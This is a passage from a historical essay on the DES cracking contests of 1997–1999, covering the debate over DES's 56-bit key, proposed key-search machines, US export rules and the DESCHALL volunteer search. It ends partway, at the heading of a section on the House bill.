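# The DES Cracking Challenges of 1997–1999 as a Precedent for Pooled Citizen Computing

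## DES, its 56-bit key and the dispute over what a search would cost

The DES cracking challenges were public contests, run between 1997 and 1999, to find secret keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the United States government had approved in 1977 for its unclassified data. RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption software, offered the prizes. The contestants had no shortcut, so they tried one key after another until one worked. At first they used thousands of ordinary computers whose owners volunteered them over the internet. Later they also used a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, commissioned for the search.

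By 1997, the dispute over the cost of searching all the 56-bit keys was more than twenty years old. Officials said a search would be too expensive to worry about, while critics said a determined government could already afford one. Both sides relied on paper designs and price estimates, and nobody had publicly run a search before that year.

### How a cipher, a key and a key search work

A cipher is a procedure for turning readable text (plaintext) into unreadable text (ciphertext) and back. When the procedure is public, as it was with DES, secrecy depends on the key, a number that controls the procedure and that only the sender and receiver know. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to the combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination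 after another.

DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1). It splits each block into two halves and scrambles them in sixteen rounds. In each round, a mixing function takes one half and 48 bits selected from the key. The cipher combines the result with the other half, and the halves change places. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) explained in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* that by the end of the sixteenth round, every bit of the ciphertext depends on every bit of the plaintext and the key. A guess with 55 of the 56 key bits right therefore yields the same sort of nonsense as a guess with half of them wrong, so an attacker can't tell from a failed guess how close it was.

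What remains is to try every key, which cryptographers call exhaustive or brute-force search. A 56-bit key is a string of 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or 72,057,594,037,927,936. Cryptographers call this set the keyspace. If the owner chose the key at random, it is equally likely to sit anywhere in the list, and so the chance of having found it equals the share of the list already searched:

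chance of success after n keys = n / 2^56

Searching a quarter of the keyspace gives a one-in-four chance of finding the key. On average, a search finds it halfway through, after 2^55 tries, or about 36 quadrillion. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the length that matters most for the export rules described below, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so finding it takes 1/65,536 as many tries as finding a DES key.

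A 1997 Pentium PC testing 250,000 keys a second would take an average of 2^55 / 250,000 = 144 billion seconds, or about 4,600 years, to find the key. It would have roughly one chance in 9,100 of finding it within the first year.

Ten thousand such PCs need five and a half months, because the work divides perfectly. Each key can be tested without knowing the result of any other test. A machine needs the text to check against and a range of keys to try, and it reports either a match or nothing. For m machines that each test r keys a second, the average time is 2^55 / (m × r) seconds, with negligible loss to coordination. Few large computations divide this easily. In a weather simulation, the calculation for each patch of sky depends on neighbouring patches, so the processors spend much of their time passing results to one another.

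The searcher needs a way to recognise the right key. In the standard version of the attack this is a known-plaintext pair, one block of ciphertext whose plaintext the attacker already has. The machine encrypts the plaintext under each key and compares the result with the ciphertext. A wrong key will match by chance once in 2^64 tries, so over the whole keyspace there is about one chance in 256 of a false match, which a second pair of blocks would expose. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, argued that attackers can often do without known plaintext. For example, ordinary computer text of the period carried a check bit in every character, and a decryption in which those bits come out right is almost certainly the true one.

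By 1993 mathematicians had found two techniques, differential and linear cryptanalysis, that could in theory recover a DES key with less work than a full search. But they worked only if the attacker had 2^47 blocks of matched plaintext and ciphertext, more than a million gigabytes. Brute force was still the practical threat, so the strength of DES depended on the length of its key.

### Who chose 56 bits

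The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, began work on computer security standards in 1972. It publicly called for encryption methods in May 1973, received little of use, and called again in August 1974. IBM submitted an algorithm based on its own research, and the bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, to evaluate it. Smid and Branstad, who both worked at the bureau, recount this history in *The Data Encryption Standard*. The bureau published the proposal in March 1975 and the final standard on 15 January 1977. Federal agencies had to use it for sensitive unclassified data, and banks adopted it too. By the late 1980s, the main American clearing system for large payments was using DES to protect messages worth $1.5 trillion a week from tampering.

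The NSA's involvement in DES worried people from the start. Whitfield Diffie, then a young researcher at Stanford University, heard of the coming standard in the autumn of 1974. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalled reasoning that the agency would not want a cipher it could not read, but that its reputation would suffer badly if it endorsed a weak one and somebody noticed. When the proposal came out, he thought the NSA had resolved this dilemma with a design that might well be sound but had a keyspace small enough to make a search difficult but possible. His Stanford colleague Martin Hellman went further, telling a workshop in 1976 that the NSA had set the key size. Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's development team, replied that IBM alone was responsible for the algorithm.

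A later Senate inquiry partly supported both sides. In *Unclassified Summary* (1978), staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". They also concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had made all the decisions and thought the key more than adequate for commercial use. The agency with the most to gain from a short key had therefore argued for one, and the public had to take its judgment that the key was sufficient largely on trust.

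Diffie and Hellman asked for a key of 128 to 256 bits. Chip makers at the workshops answered that the algorithm already strained what would fit on a single chip, and an NBS official passed on Motorola's estimate that a chip 10 per cent more complex would arrive about two years late. Smid and Branstad add that people feared a longer key would make DES products impossible to export. They also concede that vendors and users agreed a longer key would have cost little. Those users judged 56 bits good enough for 10 to 15 years.

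### The million-chip machine

In a letter to the bureau in October 1975, Hellman described an attack using a $20 million machine of one million chips, each testing one million keys a second. At a trillion keys a second, the machine would exhaust the keyspace in 20 hours and find a key in 10 hours on average. Diffie had first estimated that a search would take $650 million and a week. He and Hellman lowered the figure together and published the design in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977). Spread over the machine's working life, the price came to about $5,000 a key, and Diffie expected cheaper computing to reduce this to perhaps $50 within ten years.

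They also pointed out how sharply the cost depended on the key length. Adding eight bits would multiply the work by 256 and raise the price of the same performance from $20 million to about $5 billion, beyond even an intelligence agency's budget. Removing eight bits would lower the price to some $80,000, which almost any organisation of reasonable size could afford.

The bureau responded with two workshops. At the first, on 30 and 31 August 1976, twenty outside experts from industry, universities and government used the design of a key-search machine as a test case for forecasting computer technology. Meissner (1976) recorded the discussion in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*. A full search on the bureau's own DES equipment would take about 17,000 years. Diffie presented the million-chip design and defended it against engineering doubts.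 Large parallel computers were then hard to build because their processors had to communicate with one another. In this machine each chip communicated only with a supervisor, so adding chips did not make it more complicated. Chips would fail, perhaps every day, but a failure would matter only if the failed chip was the one due to test the right key, which was very unlikely.

Others at the workshop objected that a $10 chip could not do the job, and that existing chips would need 40 microseconds to test a key, not the one microsecond the design assumed. Even at that speed, a million chips would cover the keyspace in 33 days and find a key in about 17 on average. Price was the stronger objection. A Motorola engineer thought a single order for a million chips would cost nearer $100 apiece than $10.

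A subgroup then worked up designs of its own, with dates, costs and a rough chance that each would succeed.

| Design | Ready by | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing STAR supercomputer, modified | 1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | not given |
| Future supercomputer, modified | 1982 | $10–12 million | 5–12 years | 60–70% |
| Parallel machine of standard chips | 1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% |
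| Assembly-line processors in fast logic | 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% |
| Superconducting switches | 1990 | $50 million | 1 day | 10% |
| One million special chips | 1990 | $72 million | 1 day | 10–20% |

The bureau's summary emphasized the bottom of this table, where a machine that searched the keyspace in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not run before 1990. The fourth row is more awkward for the bureau, because its own experts put the odds at better than even that somebody could build a machine by 1982, for $13.5 million, that would find a DES key in six weeks on average. That is too slow to read a bank's traffic as it passes, but fast enough for a diplomatic message or a company's five-year plan. The subgroup on chip technology was 80 per cent confident that by about 1986 a $10 chip would test a key in half a microsecond, which was twice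 the speed Diffie and Hellman had assumed at the same price. By that estimate, the two sides disagreed by about a decade on when such chips would be available.

The second workshop met three weeks later, on 21 and 22 September, mainly to look for mathematical flaws in the cipher, and found none. Tuchman personally estimated that a machine finding one key a day would cost about $200 million, ten times Hellman's estimate. He thought it could not be ready before 1981 and had a low chance of working, and he did not believe anyone would build it. Hellman replied that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years and that the August estimates did not seem to allow for this. The chairman said that they did. When another participant objected that users could change their keys often, Hellman answered that a machine could still find some keys in their first hour. He was right, because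 the chance that a search has found the key by a given time equals the share of keys it has tried.

Branstad and colleagues reported that the meeting considered a 48-bit key too short for most applications and a 56-bit key adequate for business "at present". A 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work to search as a 48-bit key. At Hellman's rate of progress, a tenfold fall in the cost of computing every five years, a 56-bit key would be as weak after twelve years, in about 1988, as the 48-bit key that the meeting had rejected in 1976.

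In the meantime, Hellman found a cheaper attack that trades memory for time. The attacker does one full search's worth of work in advance and stores a small, carefully chosen part of the results on tape. After that, finding each new key takes only about as much work as a search on a 38-bit cipher. Hellman estimated that the machine would cost about $4 million and that each key would cost around $10 on average, compared with $5,000 by exhaustive search. The method works only if the victim has encrypted a block of text that the attacker chose beforehand, such as eight spaces, and it fails against common ways of using DES that chain each block to the previous one. Exhaustive search doesn't have these limitations, and the later estimates went back to it.

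### Wiener's design of 1993

Over the next decade and a half, new estimates kept appearing, but nobody publicly built a machine to search for DES keys. In 1981 Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems predicted that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a key every two seconds, which proved far too optimistic. In 1991 Jean-Jacques Quisquater and Yvo Desmedt proposed a "Chinese Lotto", in which a chip in every household's radio or television set would test a few keys. Diffie called the idea whimsical, but it is the closest proposal in this literature to what the volunteers did six years later.

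Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, changed the argument with his design for a key-search machine. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) complained of "unpublished and unverifiable claims" about how fast anyone could search the keyspace. To avoid adding to them, he designed the whole machine down to the logic gates, using a chip process that was already mature.

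An ordinary DES chip takes a block through sixteen rounds before starting on the next. Wiener's design was faster because it had sixteen separate copies of the round in a row, so the chip worked on sixteen keys at once and finished one on every tick of the clock. At 50 million ticks a second, it would test 50 million keys a second. Each chip would cost $10.50 to make, and a cabinet of 5,760 chips would cost $100,000. Ten cabinets, for $1 million, would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would take three people about ten months and cost another $500,000. Breakdowns were no longer a concern either, since Wiener expected one failure for every 270 keys found.

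Seventeen years earlier the bureau's experts had estimated that a machine able to find a key in a day would cost $72 million, and had given it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Wiener's design was several times faster at a seventieth of the price, and a sceptic could call little of it speculative. Wiener concluded that if only large governments had ever been able to attack DES, this was "clearly no longer true". Diffie noted that the cost was small enough to hide in one director's budget at Wiener's own company. Wiener recommended triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys, as a fairly painless fix.

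People had often proposed searching for keys with the idle time of PCs and office workstations, but Wiener dismissed the idea. DES runs slowly in software, and a good workstation of the period needed 50 microseconds to test a key. It would take 2,500 workstations to match one $10.50 chip, and about 14 million to match one cabinet. This comparison of cost was correct, but it assumed that the searcher had to pay for the workstations.

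### The 1996 report and the reply from the NSA

In November 1995 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, paid for seven cryptographers and computer scientists to meet for a day in Chicago. Matt Blaze of AT&T Research, Diffie and Wiener were among them. Their report on key lengths appeared in January 1996. It sorted attackers by budget and assumed that each would buy the best equipment it could afford, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), off-the-shelf chips that a buyer can configure for a particular task. The search times below are averages.

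| Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | infeasible |
| $400 | One FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

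Finding a DES key with custom chips in constant use would cost about $38, roughly what Diffie had predicted for 1986. The critics of 1976 were therefore right that the cost would fall, but about ten years early. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. For new systems they recommended 90 bits, because they expected computing power to double every 18 months, which would offset about 14 bits of key length in 20 years. They added that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

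Two French graduate students had already recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's web software in a few days, for free, using idle time on their school's computers. The group rated idle time as hopeless against DES, however. They estimated that a PC of late 1995 could test about 30,000 keys a second. At that speed, finding a DES key in a year on average would take some 38,000 PCs, a very large number of strangers to recruit. At the 250,000 keys a second of the Pentium in the example above, it would take about 4,600, roughly the staff of a big company or the membership of a few busy mailing lists.

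In June 1996 an anonymous four-page reply to the report, with no letterhead, circulated in Congress, and Blaze and Diffie heard that it came from the NSA. It argued that the published estimates ignored physical realities. The first machine would need about $10 million of research and development. As a builder added chips, the connections between them would multiply and slow the machine down, and heat would eventually limit its size. The estimates left out memory, and input and output would limit the speed of a very fast machine. The paper put the typical cost of a custom chip at $1,000, not $10. In place of the published estimates, it cited its writers' own experience with a Cray T3D, a $30 million supercomputer with 1,024 processors, which they estimated could search a 56-bit keyspace in 453 days.

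Blaze and Diffie replied on 18 July that the objections applied to general-purpose supercomputers but not to key search, in which the processors do not need to communicate while they work and could even be in different cities. One of their co-authors, Eric Thompson, already built loosely connected search machines and recovered keys for clients that included the FBI. Blaze and Diffie also suggested that the NSA might save money by changing suppliers, since the $10 chip price came from a manufacturer's quotation for Wiener's design.

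Blaze and Diffie were right about connections, input and output, and memory, as the details of Wiener's chip show. A controller loads the chip with one pair of texts and a starting key, then checks occasionally whether it has found anything. The chip needs no memory beyond a few registers. Heat limits a supercomputer packed into one cabinet, but each of Wiener's chips would have given off less than half a watt. All 57,600 together would have produced about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen electric heaters, and their owner could have put them in different buildings.

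The Cray comparison weakens the agency's case. If the Cray needed 453 days to search the whole keyspace, it was testing about 1.8 billion keys a second. Thirty-seven of Wiener's chips would have matched that rate, at a total cost of less than $400.

The points about money hold up better, though even at $1,000 a chip Wiener's machine would have cost about $58 million, too much for most companies but well within an intelligence service's budget. The $10 million for development is twenty times Wiener's estimate, and the reply did not address it. Whoever builds the first machine does have to pay for development, and in 1996 nobody outside government could show from experience which figure was closer. That changed in 1998, when the EFF's machine tested 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours, according to Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project*.

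### What the law allowed in January 1997

Americans could use any cipher at home, but the government controlled exports. Because software companies did not want to make a separate, weaker version for export, the limit affected domestic products too. For years, exported mass-market software had in practice been limited to 40-bit keys, using one of two ciphers from RSA Data Security. Anything stronger, including DES, needed case-by-case approval, which the government gave for some uses such as banking.

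The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) took effect on 30 December 1996 and moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. Companies could export software with 40-bit keys after a single review, which took seven working days if the software met the standard conditions. A company could export 56-bit DES until the end of 1998 if it committed to building or selling products with key recovery, a design that lets officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's help or knowledge. The company had to file a plan with milestones, and the permission lapsed unless the bureau renewed it every six months. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

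Approved companies that held customers' keys had to hand them over within two hours of a lawful government request. By the end of September 1997, forty companies had filed plans, including some of the country's largest hardware and software makers. The Bureau of Export Administration reported in *Encryption* that it had approved 32 of the plans and rejected none. Officials loosened these limits considerably within a few years.

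Exporters could sell DES abroad if they promised key recovery, a bargain that made sense only if a 56-bit key was worth having. The government was in effect presenting DES to foreign customers as the strong option, at a time when Blaze and colleagues estimated that finding a DES key would cost $38. Exporters of other goods could argue that a control was pointless because foreign firms sold the same thing, but the President ruled out that argument for encryption on the ground that answering it might expose classified information.

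The export rules also applied to people who gave software away. They exempted encryption source code printed in a book but controlled the same code on a disk, even if it was already publicly available. Most exports needed a licence for every destination except Canada. A program that searches for DES keys has to contain a working copy of DES, so anyone in the United States who hoped to recruit volunteers over the internet had to consider where those volunteers lived.

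## DESCHALL: the first public DES break, June 1997

Just before midnight on 17 June 1997, an office PC in Salt Lake City found the key to a message that RSA Data Security had encrypted with DES. The PC was one of thousands that volunteers had lent to a project called DESCHALL. This was the first time anyone had publicly found a DES key by brute force. The volunteers thought they had shown that 56-bit keys were too short to be secure. Nine days later, senior officials of the FBI and the NSA told members of Congress that the same search showed brute force was no use to the police.

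### From a mailing list to a $10,000 prize

The search began as a suggestion on cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted the public to have strong encryption. On 22 July 1996 the programmer Peter Trei asked there whether anyone was interested in a shared search for a DES key on ordinary computers. Trei (1998) recalled in *Thoughts on the demise of DES* that the idea stalled almost at once, because the fastest free DES program he knew of would test only about 9,000 keys a second on a 90 MHz Pentium, which made the project look hopeless.

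Trei rewrote the program to test about 250,000 keys a second and posted the result on 1 October 1996. On the same day, according to *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress (Nunno, 1998), Vice President Al Gore formally announced the policy of allowing 56-bit exports in return for key recovery. In *Can we kill single DES?* (Trei, 1996), Trei calculated that one Pentium would need 9,133 years to try every key, and that 20,000 of them would need less than six months. He knew that purpose-built hardware would be far more efficient, but doubted that anybody would pay for its design. He suggested using a screen saver to search while machines stood idle and offering a cash prize to attract participants. He wanted the target to be a test key so that the search would not expose anyone's real data. He also asked what would follow if the search failed, but left the question open.

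About 20 people replied within a day, and one offered a $1,000 reward. In *Can we kill single DES? #2* (1996), Trei wrote that he thought $10,000 would attract people who did not otherwise care. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, suggested that Trei take the idea to Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, and Bidzos agreed to sponsor a contest. The company had a commercial motive as well as a political one, since it could not freely sell its 128-bit ciphers abroad. When the first results came in, Bidzos told the press that 56-bit DES was "still not acceptable" for business and that the contest was meant to prove it, according to an RSA Data Security release (1997).

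RSA opened the contest on 28 January 1997. It published messages encrypted under keys of different lengths and offered $1,000 for the 40-bit key, $5,000 for the 48-bit key and $10,000 for the DES key. The 40-bit and 48-bit messages used RC5, a cipher of RSA's own with an adjustable key length.

### The 40-bit and 48-bit keys fall

Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Keys of that length were then the longest that could easily be exported. He used about 250 idle university workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour, and had searched about a third of the keyspace when he found the key. The message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997), he pointed out that many students and employees at large institutions could use as much computing power at little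 cost.

A second group found the same key a few minutes after Goldberg. Germano Caronni, a doctoral student at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, had recruited its members through newsgroups and mailing lists, and they used a program he had first written in 1992. They called themselves the Distributed Internet Crack, never met, and went straight on to the 48-bit key. They found it on 10 February, 13 days after the contest opened, having tried 162,082,778,549,251 keys, or 57.6 per cent of the total. As volunteers joined, the group's speed rose about tenfold and peaked at 440 million keys a second, as Harper (1997) reported in *48 bit challenge broken*. The group gave the prize to Project Gutenberg, which publishes free electronic books.

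Even for this small search, the number of machines is uncertain. RSA reported a peak of 3,520 computers, while the group reported more than 5,500 at one time and over 10,000 in all. The number of keys tried is much more certain because the server recorded each block of keys as it came back.

Critics said the contests were unrealistic because RSA told contestants which cipher it had used and gave them part of the plaintext, while an investigator with an intercepted message might know neither. The Distributed Internet Crack (1997) argued that encrypted e-mail and secure web connections gave an attacker much the same help, because their formats were public and their opening lines predictable. This answer was sound for commercial traffic, which was what the export rules mostly affected, but weaker for a spy's messages.

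The group's next target was DES. One of the group's estimates, by Paul Foley, was that breaking DES would take about 70 times as much work as breaking 48-bit RC5, because DES has 256 times as many keys but a computer can test each one faster. At the group's peak speed, the search would take eight or nine months on average. Caronni thought several months was possible.

### How the DESCHALL system worked

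Rocke Verser, a self-employed programmer in Loveland, Colorado, announced DESCHALL on 18 February 1997. Matt Curtin, who worked for a software company, and Justin Dolske, a graduate student at Ohio State University, helped him run it. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998) described the design, which extended Caronni's.

One computer, the key server, recorded which blocks of keys the volunteers had tested. A volunteer downloaded the client and left it running. The client first sent the server an "initial" request, which gave its version and the type of machine and asked for a block of keys, and the server assigned one in its "answer". If the client tested the whole block without finding the key, it sent a "not found" message, which reported the block as done and asked for another. The server's only other replies were text for the client to display to its owner and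 a "kill" message that shut the client down.

Block sizes were always a power of two, usually between 2^22 keys (about four million) and 2^30 (about a billion). Each client started with small blocks and requested larger ones until a block took about 30 minutes. For a 90 MHz Pentium testing 250,000 keys a second, the nearest size was 2^29 keys, which took 36 minutes.

Because clients searched keys in half-hour blocks, little equipment was needed to coordinate this large search. For most of the contest, the key server was an IBM PC with a 486 processor, already an old design, connected to the internet at 28.8 kilobits a second, the speed of a good home modem. It served about 10,000 clients. If each one called every 30 minutes, the server had to answer five or six calls a second and had bandwidth for about 650 bytes per call. Each call needed only a few numbers. The organisers kept a Pentium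 in reserve for busy periods and planned a hierarchy of servers, which they never needed.

The clients and the server exchanged messages by UDP, an internet protocol that sends single packets with little overhead. Many company firewalls blocked UDP, so the organisers wrote two relay programs. One ran inside the company's network and disguised the client's messages as web requests. The other ran on the organisers' side and turned them back into UDP. Sun Microsystems, whose machines tested the fifth-largest number of keys, took part entirely through these relays.

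The server also had to check what the clients reported, because a single false "not found" for the block that contained the right key would have sent everyone through the rest of the keyspace in vain. Each message about a block of keys therefore carried a checksum to expose accidental damage. To guard against sabotage, a "not found" message also had to include data calculated during the search, which let the server check whether the client had done the work. Volunteers could also drop out. In an earlier search for a 40-bit key, in August 1995, the server handed out 22 per cent of the keyspace and never received a reply, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

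### Why the software got so much faster

By the spring of 1997, DESCHALL's client tested about a million keys a second on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Blaze and colleagues had assumed 30,000 for a PC. At the new speed, about 1,140 PCs would find a key in a year on average, instead of 38,000. Faster chips explain part of the difference, but Trei had already reached 250,000 keys a second on a 90 MHz Pentium, a common machine when Blaze and colleagues wrote.

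Most of the improvement came from leaving out work. Standard programs recalculated the key bits for each round for every key, which took up 80 per cent of the search time. Trei cut this to less than 5 per cent, partly by trying the keys in an order in which each differs from the last by a single bit, so that little has to change. Other programmers, among them Verser and Svend Mikkelsen in Denmark, found ways to reject a wrong key before completing the sixteen rounds. Trei had reduced the number of rounds to 14, and they reduced it to below 12. By the end, Trei noted in *DES: Thank you!* (Trei, 1997), a computer could test a key faster than it could encrypt a block in the normal way.

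Late in the contest Darrell Kindred, a volunteer, wrote a client that used bitslicing, an idea from the Israeli cryptographer Eli Biham. In bitslicing, the processor handles one bit from each of many keys at the same time, so a 64-bit chip works on 64 keys together. A 500 MHz Alpha workstation tested 5.3 million keys a second this way, about 21 times as many as the PC that eventually found the key.

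By June there were 40 versions of the client for different machines. Intel-type PCs did 53.8 per cent of the searching and Sun's SPARC workstations 21.3 per cent. The client ran at low priority and used only processor time that the owner's programs left free, so the average speed per machine rose every weekend, when offices were empty.

### What the volunteers searched, and how long it took

DESCHALL grew slowly at first and then very fast, from fewer than 1,000 machines a day in early April to about 14,000 on the busiest day in June. On its best day the project tested 601 trillion keys, or just under 7 billion a second. By the end the server had recorded 78,000 different internet addresses, but Curtin and Dolske cautioned that this was not a count of machines, since some computers got a new address each time they connected and others shared one behind a relay. Curtin's company, Interhack,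 later guessed in *What DESCHALL Means* that the number of machines was 15,000 to 20,000.

A 90 MHz Pentium with 16 megabytes of memory at iNetZ, a small web company, found the key. It was the slowest of eight computers on which Michael Sanders, the company's system administrator, had installed the client (Curtin, *Brute Force*, 2005). It accounted for about one in every 28,000 keys the project was testing. The decrypted message read, "Strong cryptography makes the world a safer place." Sanders received $4,000 of the prize.

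By then DESCHALL had tested 17,731,502,968,143,872 keys, according to the data sheet reproduced in Gering (1997), *DESCHALL Press Release*. That is 24.6 per cent of the keyspace, so the volunteers were somewhat lucky, though at their final speed they would have needed only another three months to test the rest. Interhack's count of 37 quadrillion keys, or 51.8 per cent, a percentage Clayton repeated, is too high. It gives the winning key's position in numerical order, and the volunteers had not tried every key before it.

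| Contest | Time from opening to solution | Share of keys tried | Peak speed (keys a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit RC5 | 3.5 hours | about 32% | about 28 million |
| 48-bit RC5 | 13 days | 57.6% | 440 million |
| 56-bit DES | 140 days | 24.6% | 7 billion |

(The speed for 40-bit RC5 is an average.)

Many accounts of the DES search say that it took 96 days. By 17 June the contest had been open for 140 days, and 119 days had passed since Verser announced the project. The 96 days almost certainly run from 13 March, when the search was properly under way, because the winning client was built on 12 March and the project's published charts of keys tested start in mid-March. Clayton also assumes a start in mid-March. The average speed over those 96 days was about 2.1 billion keys a second, less than a third of the peak. Other accounts gave "4 months", counting from the project's announcement,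 or "5 months", counting from the opening of the contest.

Trei estimated that the searches had used about a hundred times as much computing as volunteers on the internet had used to split RSA-129, a 129-digit number, into its two prime factors. He suspected that together they were the largest calculation ever performed. His estimate assumed that the groups together had tried half of the keyspace, which was probably more than they had actually tried.

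### The border and the Swedish search

Because of the export rules, DESCHALL's download site accepted only computers in the United States and Canada. Trei had anticipated this problem in October 1996, when he asked overseas volunteers to identify themselves.

The export rules did not stop foreigners from searching. SolNET, a Swedish group, started well after DESCHALL and offered its own client to the whole world. On 20 May 1997 a subscriber to a Linux mailing list wrote in *DES-attack, OFF TOPIC* (Ruohonen, 1997) that SolNET had covered 6 per cent of the keyspace, while a DESCHALL appeal then in circulation claimed 7 per cent. He considered DESCHALL the worse project because of the export rules. DESCHALL then pulled ahead, and SolNET finished having searched nearly 10 quadrillion keys, about 14 per cent of the total.

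The two groups did not divide the keyspace between them, so they tested some keys twice. If both chose their blocks independently, about 3.4 per cent of the keyspace was searched twice, and together they covered about 35 per cent. *WE FOUND IT!* (Verser, 1997), which announced the result, thanked SolNET warmly and said that over half of the keyspace had been searched worldwide. Given the published totals, that could be true only if other groups had searched a good deal more without reporting it.

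Those duplicated keys were a modest loss. The rules did more harm by preventing volunteers outside North America from adding their machines to DESCHALL, which Curtin and Dolske listed first among the things that had held down their numbers. The rules did nothing to contain the technology in this case, since some of the best search code came from Denmark and the 48-bit search had been run from Zurich.

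Curtin and Dolske also thought the client was too much trouble for casual users, who had to install it themselves and restart it after every reboot. They warned that someone less scrupulous could hide the same program in a virus and use people's computers without asking.

### "There is no brute force solution"

DESCHALL's press release of 18 June described "tens of thousands of computers" in an "unprecedented" effort and called it one of the largest supercomputing projects ever undertaken outside government. Verser also said in the release that DES was no longer secure against a determined adversary, but the scale of the work was the more striking story. Matthew Gering, who forwarded the release to a cryptography mailing list on 22 June, complained that this emphasis had backfired, because the news coverage implied that DES must be secure if breaking it took so much effort. He suggested asking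 how long one large commercial computer with 4,096 Pentium Pro processors would need. If each processor matched an ordinary 200 MHz Pentium, the machine would take more than three months on average, which is not very alarming. Wiener's custom-chip design would have supported Gering's point much better.

Four days after Gering's message, the House Committee on International Relations held a classified briefing on the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have freed most commercial encryption from export licensing and barred the government from requiring people to hand over their keys. The speakers included FBI director Louis Freeh and NSA deputy director William Crowell. A censored transcript became public within a month. A post to the cypherpunks list, *HIR_hear Crypto Hearing Transcript* (1997), offered all 64 pages by e-mail, and the EFF's *Cracking DES* (1998)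 later reprinted the main exchanges.

Freeh told the members that thousands of computers working together for four months might decrypt one message, which would be no help in a kidnapping. Crowell said, "There is no brute force solution for law enforcement." He mocked the headlines that called DES weak, saying it had taken "78,000 computers 96 days to break one message". He added that with a 64-bit key "that same effort would have taken 7,000 years", and with a 128-bit key, 8.6 trillion times the age of the universe.

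The first of these numbers came from the volunteers' own data sheet, but Crowell should not have combined the 78,000 with the 96 days. The 78,000 counts every address that ever contacted the server, even for one day, and most did not take part for all 96 days. On the busiest day, the average address tested about 500,000 keys a second. At that speed, some 4,300 machines running for the full 96 days could have done all the work, about one-eighteenth of the number Crowell implied.

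The 7,000 years is simply wrong. A 64-bit key is eight bits longer than a DES key, so the same effort takes 2^8, or 256, times as long:

96 days × 256 = 24,576 days, or about 67 years

Interhack worked from DESCHALL's final speed and estimated that finding a 64-bit key would take 41 years on average. Trei estimated that RC5 was five to ten times slower to test than DES, but even that gives only 340 to 670 years. Crowell's 128-bit figure, 8.6 trillion times the age of the universe, contains the same error, because it equals 7,000 years multiplied by 2^64 and divided by 15 billion years. Somebody had evidently done that calculation beforehand, so the 7,000 was probably not a slip of the tongue.

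The source of Crowell's 7,000-year figure is unclear. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* estimates that a $1 million machine would need 7,000 years to find an 80-bit key and 37 days to find a 64-bit key, so somebody may have read the wrong column. Later in the briefing, Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take, and Crowell again answered 7,000 years for 64 bits. That is the right order of magnitude for a Cray. The anonymous 1996 paper gives 453 days for a $30 million Cray, and by that figure a machine a tenth of the size would need about 3,200 years to try every 64-bit key. But Crowell had first applied the number to the volunteers' effort, and the members had no way to check it in a closed room.

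Freeh's practical point was better than Crowell's arithmetic, because the FBI could not have read a kidnapper's messages in time with the volunteers' method. But DES also protected bank transfers and medical records, and a thief who wanted those could wait three months. Freeh also spoke as if the search had yielded a single message, though a key decrypts everything encrypted with it.

The main flaw in the testimony was that it treated the volunteers' effort as the effort required to break DES. Their successful search with ordinary computers set only an upper limit, and could not show how much less someone with better equipment would need. Trei had written within days of the result that using ordinary computers was probably the least efficient way to crack DES, and that it had won because the computers already existed and cost nothing to develop.

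The Justice Department repeated the argument nine months later, on 17 March 1998, when senior official Robert Litt testified to a Senate subcommittee in *Privacy in a Digital Age* (Litt, 1998). He said that decrypting one message with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months, and that the FBI obviously did not have such resources. Litt used the number of addresses on the busiest day instead of the total, which was closer to the truth but still overstated the work about fourfold. His example was also out of date, because earlier that year another volunteer group had found a second DES key in 39 days. The EFF objected that all these official estimates assumed ordinary computers, and set out to answer them with a purpose-built machine.

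### What became of the House bill

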